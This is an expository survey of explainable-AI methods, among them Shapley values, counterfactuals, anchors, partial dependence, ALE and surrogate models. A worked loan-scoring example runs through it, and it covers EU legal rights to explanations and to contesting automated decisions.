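π(S) = (d − 1) / [C(d, |S|) × |S| × (d − |S|)]

C(d, |S|) is the number of sets of that size. The weight is infinite for the empty set and the full set, which forces the attributions to add up exactly. Otherwise it is largest for sets with very few features present or very few missing. In practice, KernelSHAP runs the model on only a sample of sets, so its results are estimates. It needs fewer runs than estimating each feature's attribution separately by sampling, for similar accuracy.

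Exact Shapley values can be computed quickly for decision trees. A tree sends each input to a leaf through a short series of tests, so many sets of features lead to the same leaf. TreeSHAP, the algorithm in Lundberg, Erion and Lee's paper, goes down each tree once and tracks the proportion of sets of each size that would reach each leaf. For d features and T trees with up to L leaves each, this cuts the work from the order of T·L·2^d to T·L·(depth)². Explaining a model of 1,000 trees with depth 10 and 100 features took 0.08 seconds.

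*Quadrature-TreeSHAP* (Wettenstein, Mitchell and Yu, 2026) made this faster still. The method calculates a feature's average effect when each other feature is present with probability p, then averages the result over p from 0 to 1. For the loan, the effect of debt is −1 − p, which averages to −1.5. Eight values of p are enough to reach the precision of the computer's arithmetic, even for very deep trees. The method was up to 10.6 times faster than TreeSHAP on ordinary processors, and it has replaced the earlier code in XGBoost.

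### What takes the place of a missing feature

Except for the one with an all-zero reference, all the loan attributions so far compare the declined applicant with the same approved applicant. Suppose the lender chooses a different approved applicant, with a debt of $20,000 instead of $10,000 (I=4, D=2, Z=0). This reference has a score of 6. Income and postcode each get −2, but debt now gets 0, because both applicants owe the same. The zero means only that debt doesn't explain the difference from this reference. Each further $10,000 of debt still lowers the declined applicant's score by 2 points, but the applicant might wrongly conclude from the zero that debt had nothing to do with the decision. A lender could likewise make the postcode's attribution zero by choosing a reference from a flagged postcode.

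Researchers use three main ways of filling in missing features:

- **A fixed value** comes from a single reference input, such as the approved applicant or an average of the training data.
- **An independent draw** takes the missing values from many real cases, one after another, and averages the outputs. It ignores whether those values go with the ones we kept.
- **A conditional draw** takes them only from cases that match the values we kept.

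With independent draws, each feature's attribution is the average of its attributions for the individual references. If the references are the two approved applicants above, debt gets −0.75 and postcode −1.75. Sarpong and Commey note that independent and conditional draws agree in general only if the features are statistically independent, which they rarely are.

Replacing a feature with a fixed value or an independent draw can create inputs that never occur. If a model uses both age and years of employment, an independent draw may produce a 20-year-old who has worked for 30 years. The model's output for such a person may be meaningless, but it counts equally in the average. Covering part of a photograph with a grey square raises the same problem. A dishonest developer can exploit this by building a model that behaves well on the artificial inputs and badly on real ones.

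Conditional draws avoid impossible people, but they require estimating how the missing features vary for every combination of known ones, which is hard with limited data. They can also give credit to features that the model ignores. Suppose the lender's file includes a telephone area code, which the formula never uses but which always matches the postcode flag. If we fill in missing values from the original approved applicant but keep the two codes consistent, the postcode and the area code get −0.67 each, and debt gets −1.67. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) raises the general objection that adding a redundant copy of a feature changes the attributions of the others.

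The better method depends on the question. If a regulator asks whether the lender's formula uses the area code, independent draws give the right answer, 0, and −0.67 is misleading. A nonzero answer makes sense if the question is what we can infer from the area code about an applicant's likely score.

Users of TreeSHAP may not realise that they have chosen a way to fill in missing features. If they supply no reference cases, the software uses the proportions of training cases that went down each branch, according to *Fourier Analysis on the Boolean Hypercube via Hoeffding Functional Decomposition* (2025). This method is fast, but Wettenstein and colleagues note that it can give different explanations for two trees with identical outputs.

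### Removing words and sentences

To apply these methods to a language model, we need a number to explain and a way to remove text. For a classifier, the number is usually the score of the predicted label. For a written answer, researchers keep the original answer fixed and measure how its probability changes as they hide parts of the prompt. They usually replace a hidden word with a placeholder called a mask token. Some language models are trained on masked text, but many chatbots aren't, so a prompt full of placeholders may be very different from the text in their training data.

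Many commercial models return text without probabilities. In *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates*, Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues (2026) deal with this by training a separate network on a model's prompts and answers to score how well they fit together. They then train a second network to pick out the prompt sentences that matter most for a chosen sentence of the answer. Once trained, the second network needs no further runs of the original model. But the scores come from patterns in past answers, and Rezaee and colleagues describe the result as observational, not causal. A sentence could score highly because it shares a topic with the answer, although the training is designed to prevent this.

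### Words that matter together

Giving each word a single importance score can hide how words combine. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Knowledge Distillation for Large Language Models* (Wang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "I am a green hand means that I am a", where the next word should be "beginner". Neither "green" nor "hand" means "beginner" on its own.

An interaction is the part of the output that appears only when several features are present together. For the loan, the interaction between debt and postcode is the score with both switched, minus the two scores with only one switched, plus the score with neither switched: 4 − 6 − 6 + 7 = −1. The −5 splits into −2 for income, −1 for debt alone, −1 for postcode alone and −1 for the pair. Shapley values, like Integrated Gradients, split the pair's −1 equally between debt and postcode.

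Wang and colleagues extend the subtraction to groups of any size. The resulting interactions add up exactly to the model's output for every possible way of masking the words. This exact match is unsurprising, because n words have 2^n masked versions and the method uses 2^n numbers to match them. An explanation is useful only if a few interactions account for most of the output.

To find the few groups of words with strong joint effects, a method called SPEX needs about 20,000 runs of the model for a 100-word input. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reduces the number by using a regularity in language models: when a group of words has a strong joint effect, smaller groups within it usually do too. In samples from two tasks, when one member was dropped from a strong group, the remaining group was also among the strongest more than 80% of the time.

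ProxySPEX masks random parts of the input, runs the language model on each masked copy, and trains a set of small decision trees to predict the output from the mask. Trees are good at learning this kind of nested pattern. The method then reads the interactions off the trees and keeps the strongest, with about 200 being enough in two of the tasks. Butler and colleagues tested it on four:

| Task | Model | Parts of the input |
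|---|---|---|
| Judging film reviews | DistilBERT | 256–512 words |
| Answering questions from Wikipedia | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 64–128 sentences |
| Answering questions about a paragraph | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 256–512 words |
| Matching images with captions | CLIP | 60–85 image patches and words |

Faithfulness was measured by how well an explanation predicted the model's output for 1,000 new masks per input. On the film reviews and captions, ProxySPEX matched SPEX with about a tenth of the runs, but was only about three and five times faster, respectively. Across the tasks, it was roughly 15–25% more faithful than a linear fit like LIME's. In earlier tests, Shapley values had done worse than guessing the average output for every mask. That isn't quite a fair test, because Shapley values are meant to divide up one output rather than predict thousands of others.

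Even so, the tests used between 4,096 and 16,384 masked copies for a 256-word review. ProxySPEX also works less well when strong interactions don't contain smaller ones. Butler and colleagues acknowledge that a list of interactions is harder to read than a list of words.

*Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (Thies, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) addresses two weaknesses of ProxySPEX. The time needed to read interactions off a tree can grow exponentially with the tree's depth, and the result describes the trees, which may differ from the language model. The paper's method, ProxySHAP, reads the trees much faster, and can also estimate the interactions in the trees' errors and add them as a correction. Across 54 datasets of tables, text, images and graphs, it had lower error than ProxySPEX and an older regression method, often by orders of magnitude. Many of the models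 for tables were themselves made of trees, which could favour a tree-based method, but the advantage also held for other kinds of models.

The correction doesn't always help. Thies and colleagues recommend it mainly for inputs with fewer than 30 parts. For larger inputs, the number of masked copies should be far above n^(k−1), where n is the number of parts and k is the size of the largest groups. For a 300-word text, that means well over 300 copies for pairs of words and well over 90,000 for groups of three. When they explained how CLIP matched 200 images with their captions, using the correction took about ten times as long and didn't improve the result.

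## Finding the change that would flip a decision

A counterfactual explanation is a changed input, close to the original, that would have received a different decision. The lender could tell the declined applicant (I=3, D=2, Z=1), "With $5,000 more income and $5,000 less debt, you would have got the loan." Anyone who can run the model can check this claim by running it once. The explanation doesn't require a reference input, but somebody has to decide which changes count as small.

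Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed in 2017 to find counterfactuals by optimisation. Artelt, Olsen and Tierney (2026), in *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI*, write the problem as finding the change δ that minimises

ℓ(h(x + δ), y) + λ · θ(δ)

Here h(x + δ) is the model's output for the changed input, and y is the output we want. The function ℓ is a penalty for missing y, such as the squared difference, and θ is a penalty for the change itself, usually a distance. λ sets how much θ matters. Another version minimises θ alone, but considers only changes that flip the decision.

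Suppose the applicant's income rises by a and their debt falls by b, both in tens of thousands of dollars, while their postcode stays the same. The score becomes 2 + 2a + 2b, so approval requires a + b to be at least 1. If we measure the change by straight-line distance, √(a² + b²), the smallest change that gets the loan approved is $5,000 more income and $5,000 less debt. If we measure it by the total number of dollars, every split of $10,000 between extra income and reduced debt ties for smallest.

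The version by Wachter and co-authors can suggest a change too small to reach the threshold. If the search minimizes the squared difference from a score of 4 plus λ times the squared distance from the original input, with λ = 1, the best change is about $4,400 on each feature. That gives a score of 3.78, so the lender would still decline. A smaller λ brings the score closer to 4, but whoever runs the search has to check that the decision changes.

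Changing only the postcode also raises the score to exactly 4. Whether this counts as a smaller change depends on how many dollars a change of postcode equals under the chosen distance measure.

### What else people want from a counterfactual

The closest counterfactual may not be the most useful. In a model with hundreds of features, it might consist of forty tiny changes, more than anyone could keep track of, so many methods favour changing only a few features. A search may also return impossible inputs, such as an applicant with negative debt. One remedy is to add a second function that labels each input plausible or implausible, and accept only the plausible ones.

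People also want changes that they can make. Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, contrasts cancelling some credit cards, which an applicant can do, with becoming younger, which is impossible. Advice on how to get a better decision next time is called recourse. Whether following this advice would work depends on real-world causes outside the model.

Finally, a single counterfactual can omit other changes that would also have flipped the decision. A lender could tell the loan applicant that earning $5,000 more and owing $5,000 less would have been enough, without mentioning that living in an unflagged postcode would have been too. DiCE, a program that Mothilal, Sharma and Tan introduced in 2020, returns several different counterfactuals. The applicant could then learn that earning $10,000 more, owing $10,000 less or living in an unflagged postcode would each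 have been enough.

### Finding the smallest change can be very hard

For a single decision tree or a linear classifier, a computer can find the closest counterfactual quickly. For neural networks and most models that combine many trees, the problem is NP-hard, so no algorithm can solve every case in polynomial time unless P = NP, which most computer scientists think is false. Requiring plausible inputs can make the search hard even for a linear classifier, if the plausibility check is a neural network.

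Artelt and colleagues prove that approximate answers are also hard to find. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can guarantee a result within a factor of 2^p(n) of the best value of Wachter's formula, where n is the size of the model and p is any polynomial. This holds even for networks with one hidden layer. The proofs build models from logic puzzles, so that finding a good enough counterfactual would solve the puzzle. The factor can be this large because the formula also penalises missing the desired output, and a fast search may miss it altogether if finding any input that produces it is hard.

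These are worst-case results for yes-or-no features, and much less is known about continuous ones such as income. In practice, programs follow the model's gradient or, for trees, try random changes and keep the best. They often find useful counterfactuals but aren't guaranteed to find the closest one. An applicant should therefore read "the smallest change" as "the smallest change we found". Artelt and colleagues suggest accepting a reasonable counterfactual where that is good enough. They note that some types of model are unsuitable when only the closest will do, which gives a lender another reason to prefer a simple model.

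### Rules that keep the decision the same

A semifactual explanation describes a change that would not have flipped the decision: "Even if you had earned $9,000 more, we would have declined you." An anchor extends this idea to a rule. If an input satisfies the rule, the decision almost always stays the same, whatever the other features are. The inventors of LIME introduced anchors in 2018.

An anchor B has two measures of quality, both calculated over inputs z drawn from a neighbourhood of the input x:

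precision = P(z gets the same decision as x, given that z satisfies B)

coverage = P(z satisfies B)

For the loan, take a neighbourhood of 18 equally likely applicants, with incomes of $20,000, $30,000 or $40,000, debts of $10,000, $20,000 or $30,000, and either kind of postcode. We can build an anchor for the declined applicant by adding one condition at a time:

| Rule | Coverage | Precision |
|---|---|---|
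| Income at most $30,000 | 12 of 18 (67%) | 9 of 12 (75%) |
| … and debt at least $20,000 | 8 of 18 (44%) | 7 of 8 (88%) |
| … and a flagged postcode | 4 of 18 (22%) | 4 of 4 (100%) |

Each added condition makes the rule more reliable, but the rule then applies to fewer people. If the lender asks for a precision of 85%, it can stop at the second rule, which doesn't include the postcode. The only exception to that rule is someone who has exactly the same income and debt as the declined applicant but lives in an unflagged postcode.

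### When one counterfactual misleads

A counterfactual is a fact about one point, but people read more into it. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, imagine a 32-year-old applicant who earns $50,000 and has $4,000 in the bank. The bank declines the loan and suggests raising the balance to $14,000. She gets a raise of $5,000 a year, saves it all, and returns at 34 with the money. By then her age and income have changed too, so she is relying on assumptions that the bank never confirmed:

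- Saving more than $14,000, or earning more, would not hurt (monotonicity).
- The advice still holds if her other features change somewhat (stability of the counterfactual).

She may also assume that similar applicants would get the same decision and advice. Günther and colleagues call this property stability around the input.

All of this may be false if the boundary between approval and refusal is irregular. Günther and colleagues show a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, in which the approved region around a counterfactual is small and jagged. If the user works more hours than the counterfactual specifies, the model refuses them again. The counterfactual is formally correct, but the user cannot tell how fragile it is.

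A counterfactual is stable if the model would approve every input in some box containing it. It is stable around the input if the same change would turn refusal into approval for every applicant in some box around the original one. Günther and colleagues prove that a counterfactual with neither property is uninformative, meaning it gives no robust information about how the model behaves. Either property makes it informative, although the box may be too small to be useful in practice.

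Even though the lender's formula is smooth and monotonic, the closest counterfactual is fragile because it lies exactly on the decision boundary. If the applicant earns $5,000 more and pays off $4,900 of debt, the score is 3.98 and the lender declines again. Better advice would include a margin. The same rule applies to every applicant in a flagged postcode. The lender approves them if their income exceeds their debt by at least $20,000.

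Günther and colleagues propose that providers attach this kind of information to each explanation, on what they call an Explanation Card. Their example uses a decision tree trained on German credit data, with amounts in Deutschmarks. The card advises a declined applicant to open a savings account and put 100 marks in it. It adds that:

- The advice holds for any larger amount, as long as the applicant doesn't open a checking account.
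- Housing and other loans make no difference.
- A new job or a change in the number of dependants might alter the decision.
- Similar applicants younger than 26.5 get the same decision and advice.

Without the card, an applicant might open both accounts on the same day and lose the approval.

They also design a card for SHAP, the version of Shapley values described earlier. In their example, a doctor sees on a plot that the SHAP values for age rise from younger to older patients, and concludes that the model would give a patient a higher risk if they were older. For one patient, raising the age lowered the predicted risk, because it also changed the SHAP values of other features. The card takes the patient's 50 nearest neighbours, varies the age of each, and draws the largest and smallest changes in the prediction as a band around the plot. If the band is wide, the doctor shouldn't use the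 plot to predict what a change in age would do.

The cards leave interpretation to the provider, who can query the model, rather than to the applicant, who usually can't. But nobody has tested whether they reduce misreadings. Günther and colleagues leave user studies for later and concede that the SHAP card is harder to simplify for lay readers.

### Counterfactuals for prompts

A language model writes text instead of approving or declining, and may respond differently each time it gets the same prompt. In *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior*, Goethals, Provost and Sedoc (2026) adapt counterfactuals to this setting by adding a classifier that scores the text for some characteristic, such as toxicity or negative sentiment. They run each prompt many times and combine the scores, for example by averaging. A prompt counterfactual is a minimal set of words or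 sentences whose removal moves the combined score across a chosen threshold.

In one example, GPT-2, an early language model, generated 100 stories from the prompt "Create a horrible short story about a dog". Most had negative sentiment, but some were positive, so no single run could show what caused the negativity. Removing "horrible" raised the average sentiment above zero, but many of the stories were still negative. Someone who wanted almost no negative stories would have needed a different explanation, and might not have found one.

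The search masks one part of the prompt at a time with underscores and scores the results. If masking a single part flips the decision, that part is an explanation. The search then tries combinations of the remaining parts, smallest first, until it has found enough explanations or run out of time. On two small open models, explanations averaged just over one word for politically slanted or toxic text, and just over two sentences for sentiment, where the search masked whole sentences.

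Except in the toxicity test, each candidate was run only ten times, so chance could affect the result. In the political test, a masked prompt counted as an explanation if fewer than five of the ten articles leaned right. A prompt that produced right-leaning articles 60% of the time would pass this test about one time in six. The method is an analysis tool, as Goethals and colleagues point out, and finding the responsible word doesn't determine what should replace it.

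### The right to an explanation

In the European Union, people affected by automated decisions have some legal rights to an explanation. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions based solely on automated processing. Where the law allows such decisions, people can demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the result. Article 15(1)(h) entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved". For years, scholars disagreed about whether this amounted to a right to an explanation.

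The Court of Justice of the EU (CJEU) settled much of this dispute on 27 February 2025 in Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found her credit standing too low. Yet the information Dun & Bradstreet gave her suggested that her credit was very good. Dun & Bradstreet said only that it had given certain data about her equal weight, and that disclosing more would reveal a trade secret.

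The CJEU held that Article 15(1)(h) gives people a genuine right to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the company actually applied to their data. Neither a complicated formula nor a description of every step is enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The company must still give an explanation when the procedure is complex. If it claims a trade secret, it must show the information to a regulator or court, which weighs the competing interests case by case.

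The CJEU also came close to endorsing counterfactuals. It said that the Austrian court could find it sufficiently transparent to tell the customer how far a variation in her data would have led to a different result. This allows a counterfactual but doesn't require one, and the CJEU didn't specify which variation the company should choose or how stable the result must be.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. It covers most of the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person affected considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. But it applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the right. Górski argues that it therefore doesn't apply to credit scoring, because Article 18(8) of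 the Consumer Credit Directive already entitles borrowers to an explanation.

It is less clear when Article 86 starts to apply. In July 2026 the EU amended the Act, partly because the technical standards were late. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the amendment moved the date for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. If the new date covers all the Act's rules for these systems, it also covers Article 86. But Günther and colleagues link the delay to the requirements in Articles 8 to 15, and the law firm Steptoe notes in *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* that obligations the amendment doesn't specifically address keep their old dates. On this narrower reading, Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026.

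### Contesting a decision

Someone who seeks recourse accepts the decision and wants a better one next time, while someone who contests it argues that it was wrong and should be reversed. Wachter and his co-authors thought that counterfactuals could help with both, because they identify key variables behind a decision. In *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, Huang and Grote (2026) add that counterfactuals take little computation, work without opening up the model, and can be understood without statistical training. Children learn to reason about how the past could have gone differently when they are between five and twelve years old. The hardness results qualify the claim about computation, because in the worst case it can be hard to find any counterfactual at all, let alone the closest.

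Even so, Huang and Grote doubt that a counterfactual alone gives people enough to demand a reversal. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, give a mathematical argument for a similar conclusion. Suppose a rejected applicant learns that someone with almost identical features would have got the loan. If people this similar ought to get the same decision, the model must be wrong about one of them, but the counterfactual doesn't show which. The lender may have been right to decline the applicant and should have declined the other person too. And similar people don't always deserve the same decision. For example, only the older of two applicants aged 17 and 18 can legally borrow.

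Freiesleben and colleagues prove comparable limits for LIME and anchors, and propose three kinds of evidence that would give stronger grounds for a reversal.

Disagreement among equally good models is a strong reason to review a decision. Suppose a lender's model refuses an applicant, but the same training process could have produced many models that fit the data equally well, and 30% of them would approve the applicant. Then a model picked at random from that process has at least a 30% chance of being wrong about this person, whichever decision is correct. This doesn't show that the refusal was wrong.

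Another is an error in the applicant's data. If the applicant has paid off $10,000 of the recorded $20,000 debt, the correct score is 4 and the lender's rule requires approval. The last is new evidence about a factor the model doesn't use, such as a signed contract for a better job.

Counterfactuals can still help people find such evidence. "With $10,000 less debt, you would have got the loan" shows the applicant that the recorded debt is worth checking, though not that it is wrong. The CJEU confirmed that the opening sentence of Article 15(1) lets people obtain the data used about them, separately from the explanation. The counterfactual and the data together could be enough to overturn a decision.

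The argument also leaves out ethical objections to the lender's standards, for which counterfactuals are well suited. Freiesleben and colleagues deliberately consider only whether a decision is correct by those standards. An applicant who learns that they would have been approved with an unflagged postcode can object to the lender using postcodes at all, even if the model predicts repayment perfectly. Górski makes a similar point about a counterfactual that reveals age discrimination, but thinks a technical explanation is not enough for consumers. Górski thinks a bank should also justify its decision with the facts of the case and the relevant legal and contractual rules, as a court would.

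Both papers that find counterfactuals insufficient recommend letting people choose which ones to test. Huang and Grote suggest letting applicants test a limited number of changed inputs, and Freiesleben and colleagues argue that the GDPR may already entitle people to this. An applicant could then check whether a different postcode would change the decision, even if the lender preferred to talk about debt. Lenders would have reason to limit the number of tests, because someone with enough answers could copy the model.

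## Describing how a whole model behaves

Model-level methods summarise a model's behaviour across a whole population, as a curve, a score for each feature or a simpler model. Without them, a regulator who wants to know how the lender treats debt in general would have to read thousands of local explanations.

Any such summary depends on the population. Suppose applicants' incomes and debts each have a variance of 1 in the formula's units (tens of thousands of dollars), the average debt is $20,000, and 30% of applicants live in flagged postcodes. Suppose also that the three features are independent, so knowing one gives no information about the others.

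### Average curves and individual curves

Partial dependence, which the statistician Jerome Friedman introduced in 2001, shows how a model's average output changes with one feature. It needs the model and a set of N real cases. To find the partial dependence on debt at $10,000, we set everyone's debt to $10,000, leave their other features alone, run the model on each case and average the outputs. Repeating this for other values v gives a curve:

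PD(v) = (1/N) · Σ f(v, other features of case i)

For the lender, the curve is a straight line with a slope of −1.3, but no applicant loses 1.3 points for another $10,000 of debt. The 70% of applicants in unflagged postcodes lose 1 point, and the other 30% lose 2.

In *Peeking Inside the Black Box*, Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues (2013) proposed the individual conditional expectation (ICE) plot, which has a separate curve for each case. The lender's plot would contain lines with slopes of −1 and −2, and the regulator could colour them by postcode to see who loses more.

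A partial dependence curve can hide a feature's effect because it averages over cases. In one simulation, the outcome rose steeply with a feature in half of the cases and fell just as steeply in the other half. The partial dependence curve of a model trained on this data was nearly flat, while the curves for individual cases clearly went up or down. For a random forest that predicted house prices in Boston, the average curve for the age of the homes was also largely flat, but predicted prices tended to rise with age in areas where homes had many rooms and fall where they had few.

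Both kinds of plot show how the output responds when we change one feature and hold the rest fixed. *Causal Dependence Plots* (2023) equates this with a "natural direct effect", which leaves out the effects of other features that would change if a person's debt really changed.

### One score per feature

A model with hundreds of features has too many curves to read, so people often want a single score for each feature. The Morris method, from 1991, computes one with relatively few runs of the model. It picks a random starting input, changes one feature by a fixed step, and divides the change in the output by the step. It then changes the next feature, and so on until all d features have moved. Repeating this from r starting points, usually 5 to 15, takes r(d + 1) runs. The average size of a feature's effects measures its overall influence. The standard deviation of those effects shows how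 much they vary, either because the effect is curved or because it depends on other features.

Variance-based indices, named after the mathematician Ilya Sobol, measure how much of the variation in the output comes from each feature:

first-order index = Var(E[f | x_i]) / Var(f)

total index = E[Var(f | all features except x_i)] / Var(f)

The first-order index measures a feature's effect on its own. To compute it, we average the output at each value of the feature and see how much these averages vary. The total index also includes all the feature's interactions with other features. To compute it, we fix all the other features and see how much the output still varies. Estimating both indices for all d features takes N(d + 2) model runs, where N is often in the hundreds or thousands.

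Permutation importance, which Leo Breiman introduced for random forests in 2001, is based on prediction errors, so computing it requires the true outcomes as well as the model. We shuffle one column of the data, such as debt, so that each applicant gets somebody else's value, and measure how much the average error rises. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues, 2026) proves that this increase is closely related to the total index. If the features are independent, the error is squared and the model predicts perfectly, permutation importance is twice the total index before it is divided by Var(f).

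The lender's scores have a variance of 6.74. Of this, 4 comes from income, 1.69 from debt, 0.84 from postcode and 0.21 from the interaction between debt and postcode. If we treat the formula as a perfect predictor, the methods give:

| Feature | Morris effect: mean (standard deviation) | First-order index | Total index | Permutation importance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 2 (0) | 59% | 59% | 8 |
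| Debt | −1.3 (0.46) | 25% | 28% | 3.8 |
| Postcode | −2 (1) | 12% | 16% | 2.1 |

Income and postcode have Morris effects of the same size, but income accounts for almost five times as much variance. This is because a $10,000 difference in income is common among these applicants, while switching the postcode is the largest possible change to that feature.

The interaction accounts for only 3% of the variance, but it can still change the lender's decision. Without it, the formula would be 2I − 1.3D − 2Z + 0.6, and an applicant in a flagged postcode who earns $48,000 and owes $30,000 would score 4.3 and get the loan. The real formula gives this person 3.6, so the lender declines.

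The 3% also understates the importance of the term Z·D. Most of that term's variance counts towards the postcode's 12%, because a flagged postcode lowers the score by 2 points on average. The declined applicant from earlier (I=3, D=2, Z=1) has exactly the average debt, so the interaction adds nothing to their score. But if the lender dropped the whole term Z·D, the applicant would score 4 and get the loan.

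### When features go together

When features are correlated, permutation importance and partial dependence create impossible cases, as independent draws do for Shapley values. In *Please Stop Permuting Features An Explanation and Alternatives*, Hooker and Mentch (2019) give the example of shuffling a pregnancy column, which makes a model predict outcomes for pregnant men as often as for pregnant women. The results then depend on how the model extrapolates to these cases.

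Hooker and Mentch tested how correlated features distort permutation importance by simulating an outcome that depends on ten features with known weights. When they gave two of the features a correlation of 0.9, permutation importance ranked these two above three others with the same weight, for both random forests and neural networks. It often ranked them above a feature with a 20% larger weight. Plain linear models still gave the right ranking, because they extrapolate linearly and the simulated relationship was linear.

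Linear models with interaction terms can do much worse. Borgonovo and colleagues fitted one to the Boston house prices. Shuffling the proportion of land zoned for large plots raised its squared error by about 220, although always guessing the average price gives an error of only about 84. Restricting the shuffling to realistic combinations reduced the increase to 0.72. SHAP had the same problem. For an area with a predicted price of $6,000, it attributed $448,000 to the property-tax rate, and one of the predictions used in the calculation was about −$1 million. A random forest trained on the same data was much less affected.

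Accumulated local effects (ALE) avoid most of the extrapolation. Apley (2016), in *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models*, describes the procedure for one feature:

1. Divide the feature's range into K intervals, each with about the same number of cases.
2. For each case, run the model with the feature at the lower and then the upper end of the case's own interval, and take the difference.
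3. Average the differences within each interval.
4. Add up the averages from the lowest interval to the value of interest, and shift the curve so that its mean is zero.

The method changes each person's debt by no more than the width of an interval, so the altered cases stay close to real ones. It takes 2N runs of the model, whereas partial dependence takes K·N, which is 25 times as many when K = 50.

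Suppose flagged postcodes are more common among applicants with larger debts: 10% at a debt of $10,000, 30% at $20,000 and 50% at $30,000. The partial dependence slope is still −1.3 everywhere. The ALE slope goes from −1.1 at $10,000 to −1.5 at $30,000, because it averages only over the applicants who have those debts. A simpler method plots the average score of applicants at each level of debt, but this mixes in the effect of postcode. At $30,000 that plot has a slope of −2.1, steeper than the slope for any individual applicant.

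Apley tested ALE on 200 points where two features were almost equal and the outcome was x₁ + x₂². For a decision tree fitted to these points, the ALE curves were close to the true line and parabola, while the partial dependence curves were far off at low values. ALE is harder to interpret when features interact. For example, if a model computes x₁·x₂ and the two features are correlated, the ALE curve for x₁ is a parabola and the partial dependence curve is flat. Apley argues against reading either curve without a plot of the interaction.

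Another option is to split the data into regions where the features depend less on one another. When *GRANITE* (2026) did this with a dataset of bike rentals, partial dependence curves within the regions agreed much better with curves that use only realistic combinations of feature values.

Researchers disagree about how to score a feature's importance when features are correlated. Borgonovo and colleagues treat the total index as correct and judge other methods by it. Zhu and Apley (2025) point out in *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* that, in a linear model, a feature with weight β, variance 1 and correlation ρ with another feature has a total index, before division, of β²(1 − ρ²). At a correlation of 0.9, this is only 19% of its value for an independent feature. Borgonovo and colleagues consider the drop right because the feature carries little information that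 the other lacks, but Zhu and Apley consider it an error because the model relies on the feature as much as before. They propose an importance score based on accumulated local effects that doesn't shrink in this way.

Which score is better depends on the question, as with the ways of filling in missing features. The shrunken score misleads a regulator who asks how much the formula uses postcode, but it gives the lender a better estimate of how much accuracy it would lose by retraining the model without postcode.

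### Imitating the model with a simpler one

A global surrogate is a readable model trained on a black box's outputs instead of the right answers. In the mid-1990s Mark Craven and Jude Shavlik developed Trepan, an algorithm that extracts a decision tree from a neural network. An ordinary tree-learning program divides its training cases at every split, so it has few left to guide the lower branches. Trepan can generate new inputs that satisfy all the conditions on a branch and use the network to label them. It expands the tree first where another split is likely to increase agreement with the network most, and stops at a size the user sets.

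For a surrogate that outputs decisions, fidelity is the proportion of new cases on which it agrees with the model. Craven and Shavlik's trees agreed with their networks on roughly 86% to 96% of test cases across four problems. Fidelity differs from accuracy, since a surrogate that copies all the model's decisions, including its mistakes, has perfect fidelity.

A surrogate can have high fidelity and still omit what a regulator is looking for. Take the 18 applicants used earlier to build an anchor, with incomes of $20,000 to $40,000, debts of $10,000 to $30,000 and either kind of postcode. This tree imitates the lender:

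- Income of $40,000: approve.
- Income of $30,000: approve only if the debt is $10,000.
- Income of $20,000: decline.

The surrogate tree agrees with the lender on 16 of the 18 applicants, or 89%, without using the postcode. The postcode changes the lender's decision for only two combinations of income and debt, and the tree's two mistakes are on those combinations. The tree correctly predicts that the lender will decline the applicant who earns $30,000 and owes $20,000, but it doesn't show that someone with the same finances in an unflagged postcode would get the loan. The regulator could find this by looking at the 11% of cases where the tree is wrong.

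For numerical scores, the usual measure is R², the share of the variance in the model's output that the surrogate reproduces. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* applies R² to explanations by adding up their curves and using the sum as a surrogate. It proves that if the features are independent, the sum of the partial dependence curves is the best approximation of the model that adds up a separate effect for each feature. For the lender, this sum is the formula without the interaction, 2I − 1.3D − 2Z + 0.6, and its R² is 97%.

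When features are correlated, the theorem no longer holds and the ranking of methods changes. Partial dependence narrowly beat SHAP on all five simulated datasets with independent features. Over 13 real datasets, the average R² was 0.80 for SHAP, 0.71 for ALE, 0.70 for partial dependence and 0.54 for LIME. LIME's curves had roughly the right shapes but were too flat, and rescaling them raised its R² to 0.76. These figures measure how much of the model an additive summary can reproduce. Measuring how easily people can read a surrogate requires other metrics.

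### Combining local explanations

Another way to describe a whole model is to explain many predictions and combine the results. With Shapley values, people average the absolute values or the squares, because positive and negative values cancel in a plain average. If the reference is the whole population, the plain average is exactly zero for each of the lender's features. The average squares are 4 for income, 1.74 for debt and 0.89 for postcode, which rank the features in the same order as the Sobol indices.

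Conditional draws can still assign importance to features that the model ignores. Zhu and Apley show this for a linear model that uses only one of two correlated features. At a correlation of 0.9, the ignored feature gets about half the importance of the used one. As the correlation approaches 1, their scores become equal.

An average also loses the detail of individual cases. In their paper on LIME, Ribeiro and colleagues proposed showing people a few well-chosen explanations instead. Their method, submodular pick, starts from a table W in which W_ij is the size of feature j's coefficient in the explanation of case i. The importance of feature j is

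I_j = √(Σ_i W_ij)

If a person has time to read B explanations, the method looks for the set V of B cases with the greatest coverage:

c(V) = Σ I_j, summed over the features that appear in at least one explanation in V

Each feature counts only once, so a second explanation that uses the same features as the first adds no coverage. Finding the best set is NP-hard, but repeatedly adding the case that increases coverage most always reaches at least 63% of the best possible coverage.

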